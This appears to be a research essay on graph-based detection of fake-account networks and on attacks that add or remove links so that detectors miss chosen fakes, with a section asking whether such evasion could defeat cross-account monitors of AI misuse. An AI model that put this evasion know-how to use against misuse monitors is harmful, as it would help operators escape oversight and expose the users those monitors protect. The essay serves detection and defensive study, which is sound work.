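# Changing the links between fake accounts to escape graph-based detection, and what this means for monitoring misuse

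## Fake account networks and the graphs used to find them

Coordinated inauthentic accounts are accounts on an online platform that one person or organisation, the operator, runs together while hiding that they are connected or who is behind them. Operators use them to push political messages, inflate the popularity of products and pages, and run scams. Researchers also call them sybils, sock puppets or fake accounts. They are common. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, a survey by Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), reports that Facebook removed 1.3 billion fake accounts in 2021.

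A platform can examine an account's name, photograph, age and posts. It can also examine the account's links to other accounts. This is called graph-based detection, because in mathematics a graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). A possible weakness is that someone running fake accounts can add or remove some of the links.

### An influence operation and a trade in reviews

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that Meta traced to individuals in Israel. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and believes the network was a business working for several clients. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists, with different messages for audiences in France, Iran, Togo and other countries. Clusters of cruder, automated accounts commented on the main accounts' posts so that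 more people would see them. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". An AI model wrote the comments in bulk, fitting each to its context.

One such comment gives a moderator little evidence that the account is fake, since it is on topic and does not have to repeat anyone else's words. Hundreds of accounts that keep commenting on the same few pages are much easier to notice. Meta does not disclose which signal first led it to this network. It found the accounts while investigating suspected activity in the region, and it credits behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis for the period's takedowns as a whole.

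The trade in Amazon reviews is better documented, because researchers watched the buying. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, sampled about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups, and compared them with 2,714 competing products. A recruit typically bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. These were real people making real purchases, and sellers paid them for reviews realistic enough to pass Amazon's filters. (No single operator ran their accounts, so the coordination is looser than in Meta's case, but the detection problem is much the same.)

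The sellers could be identified by the overlap between their reviewers. The researchers linked any two products that had reviewers in common, and the products with bought reviews were tightly clustered. Sellers who buy reviews have to recruit from the people who take part in the trade, a much smaller pool than the millions of customers who might review an ordinary product. A later study, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026), used only public data and found 92.2% of a set of recruited reviewers already identified through other evidence.

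Individual accounts in a fake network can look ordinary in some ways but not in others. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 human accounts. The bots' patterns of action varied about as much as the humans', but the content they posted varied more.

### Interaction graphs and similarity networks

In an interaction graph, the nodes are accounts and the edges are recorded links between them, such as friendships, follows, replies and messages. Some edges have a direction, as when one account follows another, while others, like friendships, run both ways.

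Friendships and follows may not be enough to detect coordinated accounts, according to *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), because operators who want to stay hidden may avoid linking their accounts in these ways. Analysts therefore also build similarity networks, which link accounts that acted alike, for example by sharing the same web address within minutes of each other. In the method described in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026), the analyst starts with a two-sided network of accounts and the items they shared, then removes the items and links the accounts directly, weighting each link by how similar the two accounts' activity was.

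For example, *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) builds a graph of 49,333 accounts. It describes each account by the accounts it retweeted, the hashtags, links and words it used, and the images it shared, giving rare items more weight than common ones. It then scores every pair of accounts on each of these indicators and keeps only the highest-scoring 0.001% of possible edges. A human analyst reviews the groups of accounts that are still connected.

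Pruning matters because people also act alike for innocent reasons. Fans of one football club, for example, share the same links on match day. According to *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026), an analyst can almost always extract a dense group of similar accounts, whether or not anyone coordinated them.

### Labels, homophily and errors

Labelled accounts are those that the platform or researcher has already marked as fake or real. The detector's task is to classify the remaining, unlabelled accounts. The labels can be wrong. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan point out that some datasets count deleted accounts as fake and surviving ones as real, although real people close accounts and well-made fake accounts can last for years.

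Many graph-based detectors assume homophily, the tendency of linked accounts to be of the same kind, fake with fake and real with real. The usual measure is the homophily ratio:

homophily ratio = edges joining two accounts of the same kind ÷ all edges

The ratio can mislead when fake accounts are rare. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, of which 950 join two real accounts, 10 join two fakes and 40 join a fake to a real account. The ratio is 0.96, yet four-fifths of the fake accounts' edges lead to real users. The survey cites a large study of an actual network, the Chinese social network Renren, in which fake accounts were often inside communities of real users instead of forming a separate region.

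Two error rates describe how well a detector does. In what follows "positive" means judged fake and "negative" means judged real. The false negative rate is the share of fake accounts that the detector judges real. The false positive rate is the share of real accounts that it wrongly flags. A detector can lower either one at the expense of the other, as the Amazon study shows (there the items are products, and "fake" means having bought reviews):

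| Information given to the classifier | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 20% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 25% | 14% |
| Review text | 44% | 7% |
| All features together, including images | 17% | 12% |

Of the classifiers that used a single type of information, the network classifier missed the fewest products with bought reviews, but the text classifier wrongly flagged fewer than half as many products. About a third of the products in the full sample had bought reviews. If only one in a hundred did, the network classifier would wrongly flag roughly 20 products for every one it correctly caught.

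### Who controls a link

An operator of fake accounts can create some links without anyone else's cooperation. Two accounts run by the same operator can befriend or unfriend each other with almost no effort. On platforms where anyone can follow anyone, a fake account can also follow real users without their approval.

Other links, such as friendships, form only if a real user accepts the fake account's request. This is the survey's main reason for using graphs, since an operator can invent a profile and posts but has much less control over the account's position among real users. Refused requests also help detection, because a new account whose requests mostly fail stands out. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) includes this difference between links in its model of an attacker. Linking two of the attacker's own accounts takes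 little effort in the model, while linking to a normal user takes more because the attacker usually has to compromise that user's account first.

The platform also infers links from traces that accounts leave behind, such as shared devices, internet addresses, payment routes or timing. Meta describes a gift-card fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages. The accounts were presented as being spread across many countries, but a small number of devices connected to a disproportionately large number of them, and their posts carried coded strings that seem to have been used to track campaigns. An operator doesn't declare these links and may not know which ones the platform has inferred, but it can reduce them by changing how it works. An Iranian network in the same report used proxy addresses and clean devices to limit the overlap, but Meta still removed it.

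Some fake account networks have hardly any links to study. Meta disabled more than 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant, that had little content and few connections and were created mainly in Pakistan. Irregularities at registration helped expose them, as did machine-generated Hindi names that no native speaker would use.

### Detectors that use graphs, and what platforms disclose

Collective classification labels all accounts together, so that each account's label depends on its neighbours' labels. Every account starts with a reputation score, which is high for known fakes, low for known real accounts and neutral for the rest. The scores spread repeatedly along the graph's edges until they stop changing, and each account's final score determines its label. An unlabelled account with many fake neighbours ends up with a high score.

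A graph neural network learns the rule from the labelled accounts instead. It describes each account by a list of numbers, its features, and repeatedly combines them with the features of the account's neighbours. Training adjusts how it combines them. The network can pick up subtler patterns than "fakes link to fakes", but it still depends on which edges are present.

Clustering looks for groups of similar accounts and needs no labels. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) applies it to GitHub, a software-sharing site where users "star" projects they like and merchants sell stars in batches. The paper searches for lockstep behaviour, in which a group of accounts stars the same group of projects, each project within a short window of time. Merchants struggle to avoid this pattern because they promise delivery by a set date. Together with a second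 test, for throwaway accounts, the search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars across 18,617 projects. It caught 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that others had already confirmed.

Large platforms say they use graphs to detect abuse but disclose few details. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, most of them Facebook employees, write in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* that social networks combine machine-learning classifiers with graph analysis. The Facebook system described in most detail classifies an account partly by the people and things it connects to. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system runs continuously on all users and has cut the number of abusive accounts by an estimated 27% beyond what other methods catch. Google researchers built a similarity network to detect abuse on YouTube, and *Grale* (2020)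 reports that abusive items were 6 to 16 times more likely than safe ones to have a connection in it. Amazon says its tools against fake reviews include graph neural networks. According to Wang and Gong, companies have also deployed collective classification against fraudulent users.

These disclosures omit most of what an outsider would need to judge how easily the systems fail. Amazon reports blocking more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, for instance, but that count doesn't show what share of genuine reviews were blocked or what share of fake ones were missed. The platforms also do not say how much they rely on the graph compared with other evidence. A mistake can do more harm when a platform acts against a group rather than a single account. Meta takes down each adversarial network as a whole, so a mistaken link could cause an uninvolved user's account to be removed with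 it.

### An argument from social networks to AI monitors

Since at least 2018, researchers have tested structural evasion, which means adding or removing edges so that an unchanged classifier misses an account. The attacker in these experiments usually has an edge budget, a cap on the number of edges it may change. Wang and Gong raised the false negative rate for their chosen accounts from 0 to above 90% in many cases.

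Companies that sell access to AI models face a related problem, because an operator can spread one campaign over many accounts so that no single conversation looks alarming. The companies have banned networks of such accounts, and some monitoring is now cross-account, meaning that it judges activity from several accounts or sessions together. If changing the links between accounts defeats graph-based detection on social networks, it might defeat these monitors too.

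1. Graph-based detectors rely on edges that an operator can change.
2. A few changes are enough to make a detector miss the operator's accounts.
3. The operator can afford those changes, and the campaign remains useful after them.
4. Classifiers built to withstand changed edges do not restore detection.
5. No independent signal remains, that is, no evidence that would still expose the accounts once the edges have changed.
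6. Monitors of AI-assisted campaigns work in the same way as the detectors in the experiments.

The conclusion would be that operators can evade those monitors just as easily. It depends on all six premises, which require different kinds of evidence. Researchers can measure on a dataset whether changing a few edges causes a classifier to make errors. To judge whether a campaign survives the changes, they need to know what its operator wants from the accounts. To judge whether an AI company's monitor resembles a social network's classifier, they need details of systems that outsiders can see only in part.

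## How labels spread from known accounts to their neighbours

Detectors differ in how much they rely on edges that an operator can change. Collective classification relies almost entirely on edges, and its simplest version can be written as one equation.

### The propagation equation

Wang and Gong study linearised loopy belief propagation, which gives each account a starting score called a prior. The prior is positive for known fakes, negative by the same amount for known real accounts and zero for unlabelled accounts. All edges have the same weight, which sets how strongly two linked accounts affect each other. In each round, the detector recalculates every account's score as its prior plus the weight times the sum of its neighbours' current scores. It classifies accounts with final scores above zero as fake and those with final scores below zero as real.

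The final scores satisfy

p = q + w A p

- p is the list of final reputation scores, one for each account.
- q is the list of prior scores.
- A is the adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every account. It has a 1 where two accounts have a link and a 0 where they don't, so multiplying A by p adds up the scores of each account's neighbours.
- w is the weight.

Suppose w is 0.1, known fakes start at +0.5 and known real accounts at −0.5. An unlabelled account has links to two known fakes and one known real account. After one step its score is

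0 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.05

The new score then affects the three neighbours. The fakes rise to about 0.505 and the real account to about −0.495, which pushes the unlabelled account up a little further. It settles at about 0.052, and the detector flags it. An account whose only link was to this one would settle at about 0.005, so the detector would flag it too, although it has no link to any known fake. If an account has equal numbers of known fakes and known real accounts as neighbours, and no others, their contributions cancel and its score is zero. (Published versions differ on how to classify an exact tie.)

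*Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2018) derives the same equation from probabilities. A score is roughly the probability that the account is fake, minus one half. The weight is the probability that two linked accounts are of the same kind, minus one half, then doubled. A weight of 0.1 means that linked accounts match 55% of the time, and a score of 0.05 means a 55% chance that the account is fake. The exact formula multiplies the neighbours' influences together. The linear version adds them, which is a good approximation only while the total influence is small. With twenty known fakes as neighbours, the account in the example would score more than 1, although a probability minus one half can't exceed 0.5. For well-connected accounts, the score's sign and its use in ranking are still informative, but the score can't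 be read as a probability.

The scores settle if and only if w is below one divided by the largest eigenvalue of A (a number that grows with how densely the graph is connected). Any w below one divided by the number of links of the best-connected account meets this condition. If one celebrity has a million followers, that rule requires a w below a millionth, but Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that the scores still settled when they used the average number of links instead.

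Apart from w, the calculation uses only the links and the priors. In the example, one more link to a known real account would bring the score to zero. A wrong label can change the score more. If one of the two "known fakes" is a real user whom a moderator mislabelled, the correct score is −0.052, and the detector has flagged an account that it should have passed. A platform can add other evidence through q, for instance by taking the priors from a classifier that uses profiles and behaviour.

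Random labelling errors are less of a problem than the example suggests, because they partly cancel over many neighbours. Wang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a share of the training accounts in a small Facebook graph to which they had added a fake region. The linear method with one weight still worked with up to 40% of the labels wrong. The test doesn't cover non-random errors, such as those that arise when an operator gets fake accounts onto a list of trusted users.

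### Other families of classifier

| Family | What it takes from the graph | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | How easily a walk along the links gets from known accounts to each other account | Fast; the calculation settles | Most versions use only one kind of label and tolerate few wrong ones |
| Standard belief propagation | Messages passed both ways along every link | Uses both kinds of label; tolerates many wrong ones | Slow, needs more memory and may never settle |
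| Linearised belief propagation | The sum of the neighbours' scores | Uses both kinds of label; fast; settles if w is small | Treats every link alike |
| Learned edge weights | The links, plus an estimate of how informative each one is | More accurate when the estimates are good | Needs an extra learning step, and new weights when the graph changes |
| Graph neural networks | The features of an account and its neighbours, combined by a learned rule | Can use profiles and posts as well as links | Basic versions do badly when fakes link mostly to real accounts |

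In standard belief propagation, the message from one account to another leaves out what the recipient contributed, so an account's influence does not come straight back to it. But all social networks contain loops, so the influence can still return by a longer route, and the scores may swing back and forth indefinitely. The linear version drops the messages, and Wang and colleagues found it about ten times faster and slightly more accurate than the standard version.

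Giving every link the same weight is crude, because a link between old school friends gives a platform more information than a link to someone who accepts every request. One method that Wang and Gong describe learns the weights while it spreads the scores. It raises the weight of a link when the two accounts currently seem to be of the same kind and lowers it when they don't. *Integro* instead uses users' activity to predict which real accounts are likely to befriend fakes, and gives their links much lower weights before it runs a random walk. At Tuenti, a Spanish social network, its precision (the share of flagged accounts that really are fake) was up to ten times that of an unweighted method, according to Boshmaf (2016). The method helps as long as its predictions of which accounts will befriend fakes are better than random.

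Graph neural networks can use the most information, but the links do not always improve their results. A basic graph neural network averages the features of neighbouring accounts, which makes linked accounts look more alike. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) points out that this works badly for bot detection, because a bot can easily follow real users or reply to them. *BSG4Bot* (Miao, Liu and Gao, 2024) compared models on three sets of labelled Twitter accounts. On one of them, TwiBot-20, a neural network that ignored links reached 83.9% accuracy, while a basic graph neural network reached 77.5%. The network that ignored links was also more accurate on the other two sets, by about a percentage point or less.

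Newer models allow for neighbourhoods that mix fake and real accounts. Two of these reached about 88% on TwiBot-20. On TwiBot-22, which has a million accounts, neither quite matched the accuracy of the model that ignored links, although both did better on F1, a measure that depends more on finding the bots. Other designs change the graph before classifying the accounts, by adding edges between accounts that look similar or removing edges between accounts that look different. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) describes a system that adds edges. These designs base similarity on profiles and posts, which the operator controls.

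### Guarantees that limit undetected fakes

Several of the older random-walk methods came with a mathematical guarantee that only a limited number of fake accounts can go undetected, however many an operator creates. The limit depends on g, the number of links between fake and real accounts.

The guarantees assume that only a few links join the real accounts to the fake ones, and that the real region is well connected and "fast-mixing". In a fast-mixing network of n accounts, a random walk is about equally likely to be crossing any of the links after a number of steps proportional to log n, wherever it started. A short walk from a real account can therefore reach most of the real region but will rarely cross into the fake one. Adding more fake accounts doesn't help the operator, because it doesn't create more links to real accounts.

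SybilGuard, published in 2006, was a protocol for peer-to-peer systems, in which no central company can check identities. Each participant sends out a route of fixed length through the network, and one participant accepts another if their routes meet. All the routes that enter the real region over the same link merge and follow the same path from there, and each route can vouch for only one identity. A single link can therefore admit no more fakes than the route has steps. For n honest participants that is on the order of √n log n fakes per link. The same research group reduced this to the order of log n in a second protocol. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, report what the difference means in a simulated network of a million honest participants:

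| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per fake-to-real link | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Links at which the guarantee stops holding | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Links needed for accepted fakes to outnumber honest participants | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

Yu and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better, because each link must let in at least a constant number of fakes.

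Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues present SybilRank in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. It adapts the idea for a company that can see its whole network. The method places a fixed amount of "trust" on a few real accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its neighbours. After about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts, the method divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result.

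Stopping early is essential. In a small example in the paper, five real and four fake accounts share 648 units of trust, which all start on two of the real accounts. After four rounds, every real account has more trust per link than any fake. After more than fifty rounds, trust per link is the same everywhere, so the ranking no longer separates real accounts from fakes. If the fake-to-real links are placed at random and the real region is fast-mixing, the number of fakes that rank above real accounts is at most on the order of g log n.

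Real networks may not meet these conditions. Yu and colleagues found that random walks mixed within 10 to 20 steps on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors, but Cao and colleagues cite later measurements in which some networks mixed more slowly than expected. The size of g matters more. SybilLimit's designers had in mind links that represent real-world trust between people, but a friendship on a social network may mean only that someone accepted a request.

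### Whom fake accounts link to

Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, tested the assumption on Renren, the Chinese network mentioned earlier. The company gave them data on 667,723 fake accounts that it had banned. Only 20% had a link to even one other fake. (The paper's introduction puts the figure nearer 30%.)

Most of the fakes that did have such links belonged to one connected group of 63,541 accounts. This group had 134,941 links among its own members and 9.8 million to real users, about 155 per fake. At SybilLimit's rate of ten undetected fakes per link, up to 98 million fakes could go undetected. That is far more than the group contains, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that any of them would be detected. Every other connected group also had more links to real users than among its own members.

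The links between fakes were mostly accidental. If an operator had deliberately joined its accounts together, those links would probably have come before the requests to strangers. But in a sample of 1,000 accounts from the large group, the links between fakes were scattered almost at random through each account's history. Yang and colleagues suggest that fakes befriended each other because the operators' software looked for popular users, successful fakes become popular, and fakes accept nearly every request they receive. The operators were mostly advertising and needed real users as an audience, so they probably weren't trying to fool a graph-based detector.

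The fakes' links still helped to expose them. Real users accepted only 26% of the fakes' friend requests, compared with 79% of requests from ordinary users, and the fakes' friends seldom knew each other. A simple detector, which doesn't need fakes to cluster together, combined these two measures with the rate of friend requests. It caught 98.7% of 1,000 known fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 real accounts.

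On Tuenti, by contrast, fake accounts were rarely isolated from each other. The network was open by invitation only, so every fake account began with a link to whoever had invited it, and an operator could use one fake to invite the next. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti's 11 million users, and staff inspected samples from the bottom of the ranking. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with only about 5% of the accounts that users reported.

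Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to Renren lacking even simple classifiers to filter out crude fakes before they made friends. This fits poorly with Yang and colleagues' report that Renren already had several detection techniques, which had caught about 560,000 of the accounts studied. Some of the difference is probably due to how each study found its fakes. About 100,000 of the Renren accounts came from a detector that looks for accounts befriending many unconnected strangers. The finding that fakes cluster at Tuenti comes from the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, and SybilRank ranks accounts low when they are poorly connected to real users. Higher up the list, the share of fakes fell abruptly from 90% to about 50% and then 10%, which the researchers attribute to fakes that had made many real friends. They were not allowed to publish how many fakes SybilRank missed,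 so its false negative rate at Tuenti is unknown.

Later data from Twitter look more like Renren. Wang and colleagues used a graph of 42 million accounts. They classed an account as fake if Twitter had suspended it, which gave 205,355 fakes. The fakes had an average of 182 links each to real users, but a follow in either direction counted as a link, so many of these links needed nobody's consent. Wang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real account. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

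| Method | AUC | Fakes among the 10,000 accounts ranked most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| SybilRank | 0.37 | 0.33% |
| Standard belief propagation | 0.76 | 77.5% |
| Linearised belief propagation, one weight | 0.80 | 95.8% |

SybilRank did worse than chance, but the methods that also start from known fakes still produced useful lists for human reviewers. So a network can violate the assumption behind the guarantees and still contain enough information to find many fakes. The results depended on training with equal numbers of fake and real labels. With the original random sample, in which real accounts vastly outnumbered fakes, every method did worse than chance, and the researchers did not determine why.

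In TwiBot-22, Miao and colleagues found that on average 12.7% of a bot's neighbours were bots, while 97.5% of a human's neighbours were human. Bots make up 14% of the accounts, so they seem to link to one another about as often as they would by chance. The comparison is rough because the paper's average for all accounts, 58.5%, is lower than those two figures and the share of bots imply.

A detector's accuracy also depends on which links it uses. On another Twitter dataset, *Enhancing Twitter Bot Detection via Multimodal Invariant Representations* (2024) found that an account's followers distinguished bots from real users better than the links the account had made itself, though by only 1.46% in accuracy. This difference is consistent with the idea that links chosen by other people are harder to fake.

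Facebook has gone furthest in using people's choices to accept or refuse friend requests. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) describes SybilEdge, a system designed to catch fake accounts in their first week, before they have enough links for the older methods to work. A high rate of refused requests was a weaker sign of a fake account on Facebook than on Renren, since many fakes were rarely or never refused. SybilEdge instead uses which users a new account sends requests to and how each of them responds. Over a third of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept requests from one kind of account, real or fake, as from the other. SybilEdge therefore treats acceptance by someone who usually refuses fakes as evidence that the sender is real, and gives no weight to acceptance by someone who accepts everyone.

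This requires far more labels than the older methods assumed, and Facebook had confident labels for most of its active users. For new accounts that had sent more than 15 requests, SybilEdge reached an AUC of 0.91. The results were scored against labels from Facebook's own classifiers, so fakes that those classifiers never caught counted as real. Part of this performance depends on whom the account sends requests to, which the operator controls. Breuer and colleagues note that ignoring this information would make the system harder to fool, but the AUC fell to 0.80 when the system used only the recipients' responses.

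## What happens when edges are changed

In collective classification an account's score depends on its links, so an operator who changes enough of them will eventually change the label. Only experiments can show how many changes that takes and how carefully the operator has to choose them. Wang and Gong carried out the first systematic study in 2019. Earlier attacks of this kind had mostly targeted graph neural networks, but Wang and Gong attacked linearised loopy belief propagation, which adds up the scores of each account's neighbours. They chose it because it was among the most accurate methods and it gives every edge the same weight, which makes an attack easier to calculate.

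### The attacker's aim, knowledge and budget

The attacker in the study runs many fake accounts and wants the classifier to label a chosen group of them, the targets, as real. The study measures success by the false negative rate among the targets, so an attack can succeed even if the classifier catches all the attacker's other fake accounts.

The attacker can add or remove edges that involve a target, but can't change an edge between two real users. The edge budget limits the number of changes for each target. By default, there are 100 targets with a budget of 20 changes each, so the attacker can change at most 2,000 edges in total.

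Wang and Gong vary what the attacker knows about three things:

- the classifier's parameters, meaning the edge weight and the size of the starting scores
- the labelled accounts from which the scores spread
- the graph

An insider might know the parameters, the labels and the whole graph. An outsider might have to guess the parameters, make up substitute labels and work from a part of the graph collected with a web crawler. In every case, the attacker knows its own accounts and the links between them.

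The study also varies the cost of each change. In the equal-cost setting, every change costs 1. In the second setting, costs are random numbers between 1 and 10. In the third, called unequal costs, changing a link to another fake account costs 1, changing a link to a real user whose account the attacker has taken over costs 10, and changing a link to any other real user costs 100.

The attacker starts with 100 such compromised accounts, picked at random. Wang and Gong stress that the cost numbers only simulate differences in difficulty and may have no real-world meaning. The attack tries to keep the total cost down, but the only limit on it is the cap of 20 changes per account.

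### The four graphs

| Graph | Accounts | Average links per account | What a link means | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,039 | 44 | Friendship | Copies of the real accounts |
| Enron | 33,696 | 11 | At least one email exchanged | Copies of the real accounts |
| Epinions, a review site | 75,877 | 21 | Trust between two reviewers | Copies of the real accounts |
| Twitter | 21,297,772 | 25 | Two users follow each other | 145,183 accounts that Twitter suspended |

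The first three graphs have no labelled fakes, so Wang and Gong duplicated every account and link, treated the copy as the fake region, and joined it to the original with 10,000 random links. Wang and colleagues had used the same method in their own tests because fakes generated from a standard mathematical model of a network don't form communities, and their friends rarely know each other. A detector's results could then depend on this artificial difference between the real and fake regions.

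The classifier started from 100 labelled fakes and 100 labelled real accounts on each of these graphs, and from 3,000 of each on Twitter.

### False negative rates after the attack

Before the attack, the classifier caught every target on all four graphs. The next table gives the share it missed after it, when the attacker knew the parameters, the labels and the whole graph. Each range covers three ways of picking the targets: at random, as a connected group, or from the fake accounts closest to real users.

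| Graph | Random changes | Chosen changes, equal costs | Chosen changes, unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2–4% | 78–96% | 60–69% |
| Enron | 2–6% | 100% | 89–92% |
| Epinions | 2–3% | 98–100% | 86–92% |
| Twitter | 1–2% | 85–88% | 82–85% |

Changing edges at random had almost no effect, so the classifier can cope with people making and dropping friends in no particular pattern. The damage came from choosing which edges to change. Even a simple rule of thumb, which Wang and Gong included for comparison, made the classifier miss 31% to 76% of the targets, so an operator could do some harm without the full method.

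*Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test by defenders of an online shop in which a small number of changes did much less damage. Their graph neural network links visits to the pages viewed and also uses attributes of each visit. Changing two edges per bot visit lowered its AUC only from 0.971 to 0.958, though heavier changes hurt it more. The changes imitated ordinary browsing in a general way and were not calculated to defeat this classifier, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

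Most of the changes in Wang and Gong's attack added links. Wang and Gong suggest this is because most pairs of accounts have no link, so there are many more links to add than to remove. On Facebook and in this version of the Twitter graph, an attacker can add a link to a real user only if that user agrees or the attacker controls the user's account.

The unequal-cost results depend on the compromised accounts, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that the attack works when real users are hard to reach. Dividing the total costs by the number of changed edges gives an average of about 9 to 15 per edge. Changing a link to a real user outside the attacker's control has a cost of 100, so at most about one in seven changes can have involved such a user. The rest involved the 100 compromised users or the attacker's own fakes. An operator who had not taken over any real accounts might do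 considerably worse.

The false negative rate rose with the number of changes allowed per account. When Wang and Gong varied the number of targets, the total cost grew in proportion, but the false negative rate stayed about the same. In this model, then, trying to hide more accounts does not make the attack less likely to work.

### Why the densest graph resisted best

Of the three graphs with copied fakes, Facebook was the hardest for the attacker. Wang and Gong attribute this to its density, since each changed link matters less when an account has many others. Twenty changes is nearly twice the average number of links for an Enron account, but less than half the average for a Facebook account.

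In *Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections*, Xu, Du and Zeng (2020) attacked the same classifier and found a similar contrast. The classifier missed at most about half of the targets on Facebook but up to all of them on Enron.

Density helped detection less when the targets were connected to each other. With equal costs, the classifier missed 78% of randomly picked targets on Facebook but 94% of a connected group. Connected accounts affect one another's scores, so when some pass as real, the others' scores fall too.

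In Wang and Gong's figures, the rate was lower on Twitter than on Facebook in four of the nine combinations of cost setting and target choice, although they write that the attack was least effective on Facebook in every combination. For connected targets with equal costs, for example, it was 88% on Twitter and 94% on Facebook. Density may explain this as well. The Twitter average of 25 links covers all accounts, but *SybilFuse* (2018), which used the same graph, found that each fake had about 127 real neighbours on average, so twenty changes would affect only a small part of such an account's links.

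Whether the changes needed are only "a few" depends on what they are compared with. Two thousand edges are a tiny fraction of the 265 million in the Twitter graph, but for a single account with 11 links, 20 changes amount to replacing most of its neighbourhood.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

Wang and Gong found that keeping a classifier's details secret helped protect it only a little. They tested this mainly on Epinions, with a connected group of targets and equal costs.

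An attacker who guessed an edge weight of 0.5, when the true value was 0.01, still made the classifier miss 88% of the targets, compared with 99% for an attacker who knew the true value. A wrong guess about the size of the starting scores made hardly any difference. An attacker who didn't know the labelled accounts could use a substitute set. As this set grew, the false negative rate rose steeply and then levelled off near its full-knowledge value. Knowing only 20% of the real accounts and the links between them was nearly as good as knowing the whole graph. The patterns were similar on the other graphs, and when the attacker lacked all three kinds of knowledge at once.

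Twenty percent is still about 15,000 accounts on Epinions, and would be around 4 million on Twitter. Whether an outsider could collect that much depends on how many friend or follower lists the platform makes public and how well it blocks crawlers.

The model also gives the attacker an advantage by assuming that all the fake accounts belong to one attacker, who knows every link between them. In the three graphs with copied fakes, these accounts make up half the network. The accounts that Twitter suspended presumably belonged to many different operators, each of whom would have known much less.

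### Transfer to other classifiers

The attacker may not know which kind of classifier a platform uses. Wang and Gong therefore took the edges that they had changed to fool linearised belief propagation and ran seven other methods on the altered graph. These are the results for Facebook, with connected targets and equal costs:

| Classifier | Missed before the attack | Missed after the attack |
|---|---|---|
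| Linearised belief propagation | 0% | 94% |
| Learned edge weights | 0% | 93% |
| Standard belief propagation | 1% | 92% |
| Random walk | 3% | 92% |
| LINE | 1% | 85% |
| DeepWalk | 4% | 71% |
| node2vec | 4% | 69% |
| Graph convolutional network | 5% | 54% |

The collective classifiers failed almost equally. Learning the edge weights gave almost no protection, even though that method recalculates its weights from the altered graph. On Twitter, too, the other collective classifiers missed 80% to 82% of connected targets.

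LINE, DeepWalk and node2vec turn each account's position in the graph into a list of numbers, which an ordinary classifier then uses. The graph convolutional network, a basic graph neural network, was the least affected, and Wang and Gong speculate that this is because it uses more complex patterns in the graph. But Nettack, an earlier attack designed for graph convolutional networks, made it miss 64% of the same targets. Nettack worked poorly against the collective classifiers, none of which missed more than 33%, so the best changes for fooling one type of classifier are evidently not the best for another.

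The evidence is more limited for neural methods than for collective classifiers. The graph convolutional network needed too much memory to run on Epinions or Twitter, so its results come only from the two smallest graphs. On Enron, it missed 28% of connected targets before the attack and 58% after, so the attack accounts for only about half of the misses after the attack.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in different classifiers. In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) found that changing edges substantially reduced the accuracy of a collective classifier that learns from each node's own features as well as its links. According to Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, later work has extended the finding to neural bot detectors, but research on such attacks is still limited.

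### Harm to real accounts and changes in local structure

The attack also made the classifier flag more real users, although that was not its aim. Wang and Gong report false positive rates for the three graphs with copied fakes, with equal costs:

| Graph | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1% | 9–11% |
| Enron | 1% | 3–4% |
| Epinions | 0% | 10% |

They describe the increase as slight, but on Epinions a rate of 10% would mean that about 7,600 real reviewers were wrongly flagged while at most 100 fakes escaped. The attacker changed no more than 2,000 edges, each involving a target, so at most 2,000 real reviewers had their own links changed. Most of the wrongly flagged reviewers would therefore be people whose scores rose only because of changes elsewhere in the graph.

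This matters for any platform that removes accounts automatically. If the platform lowers its flagging threshold to catch the hidden fakes, it will flag even more real users. An attacker could also try to cause false positives on purpose so that the platform gives up on the detector. Wang and Gong mention this possibility but leave it for future work.

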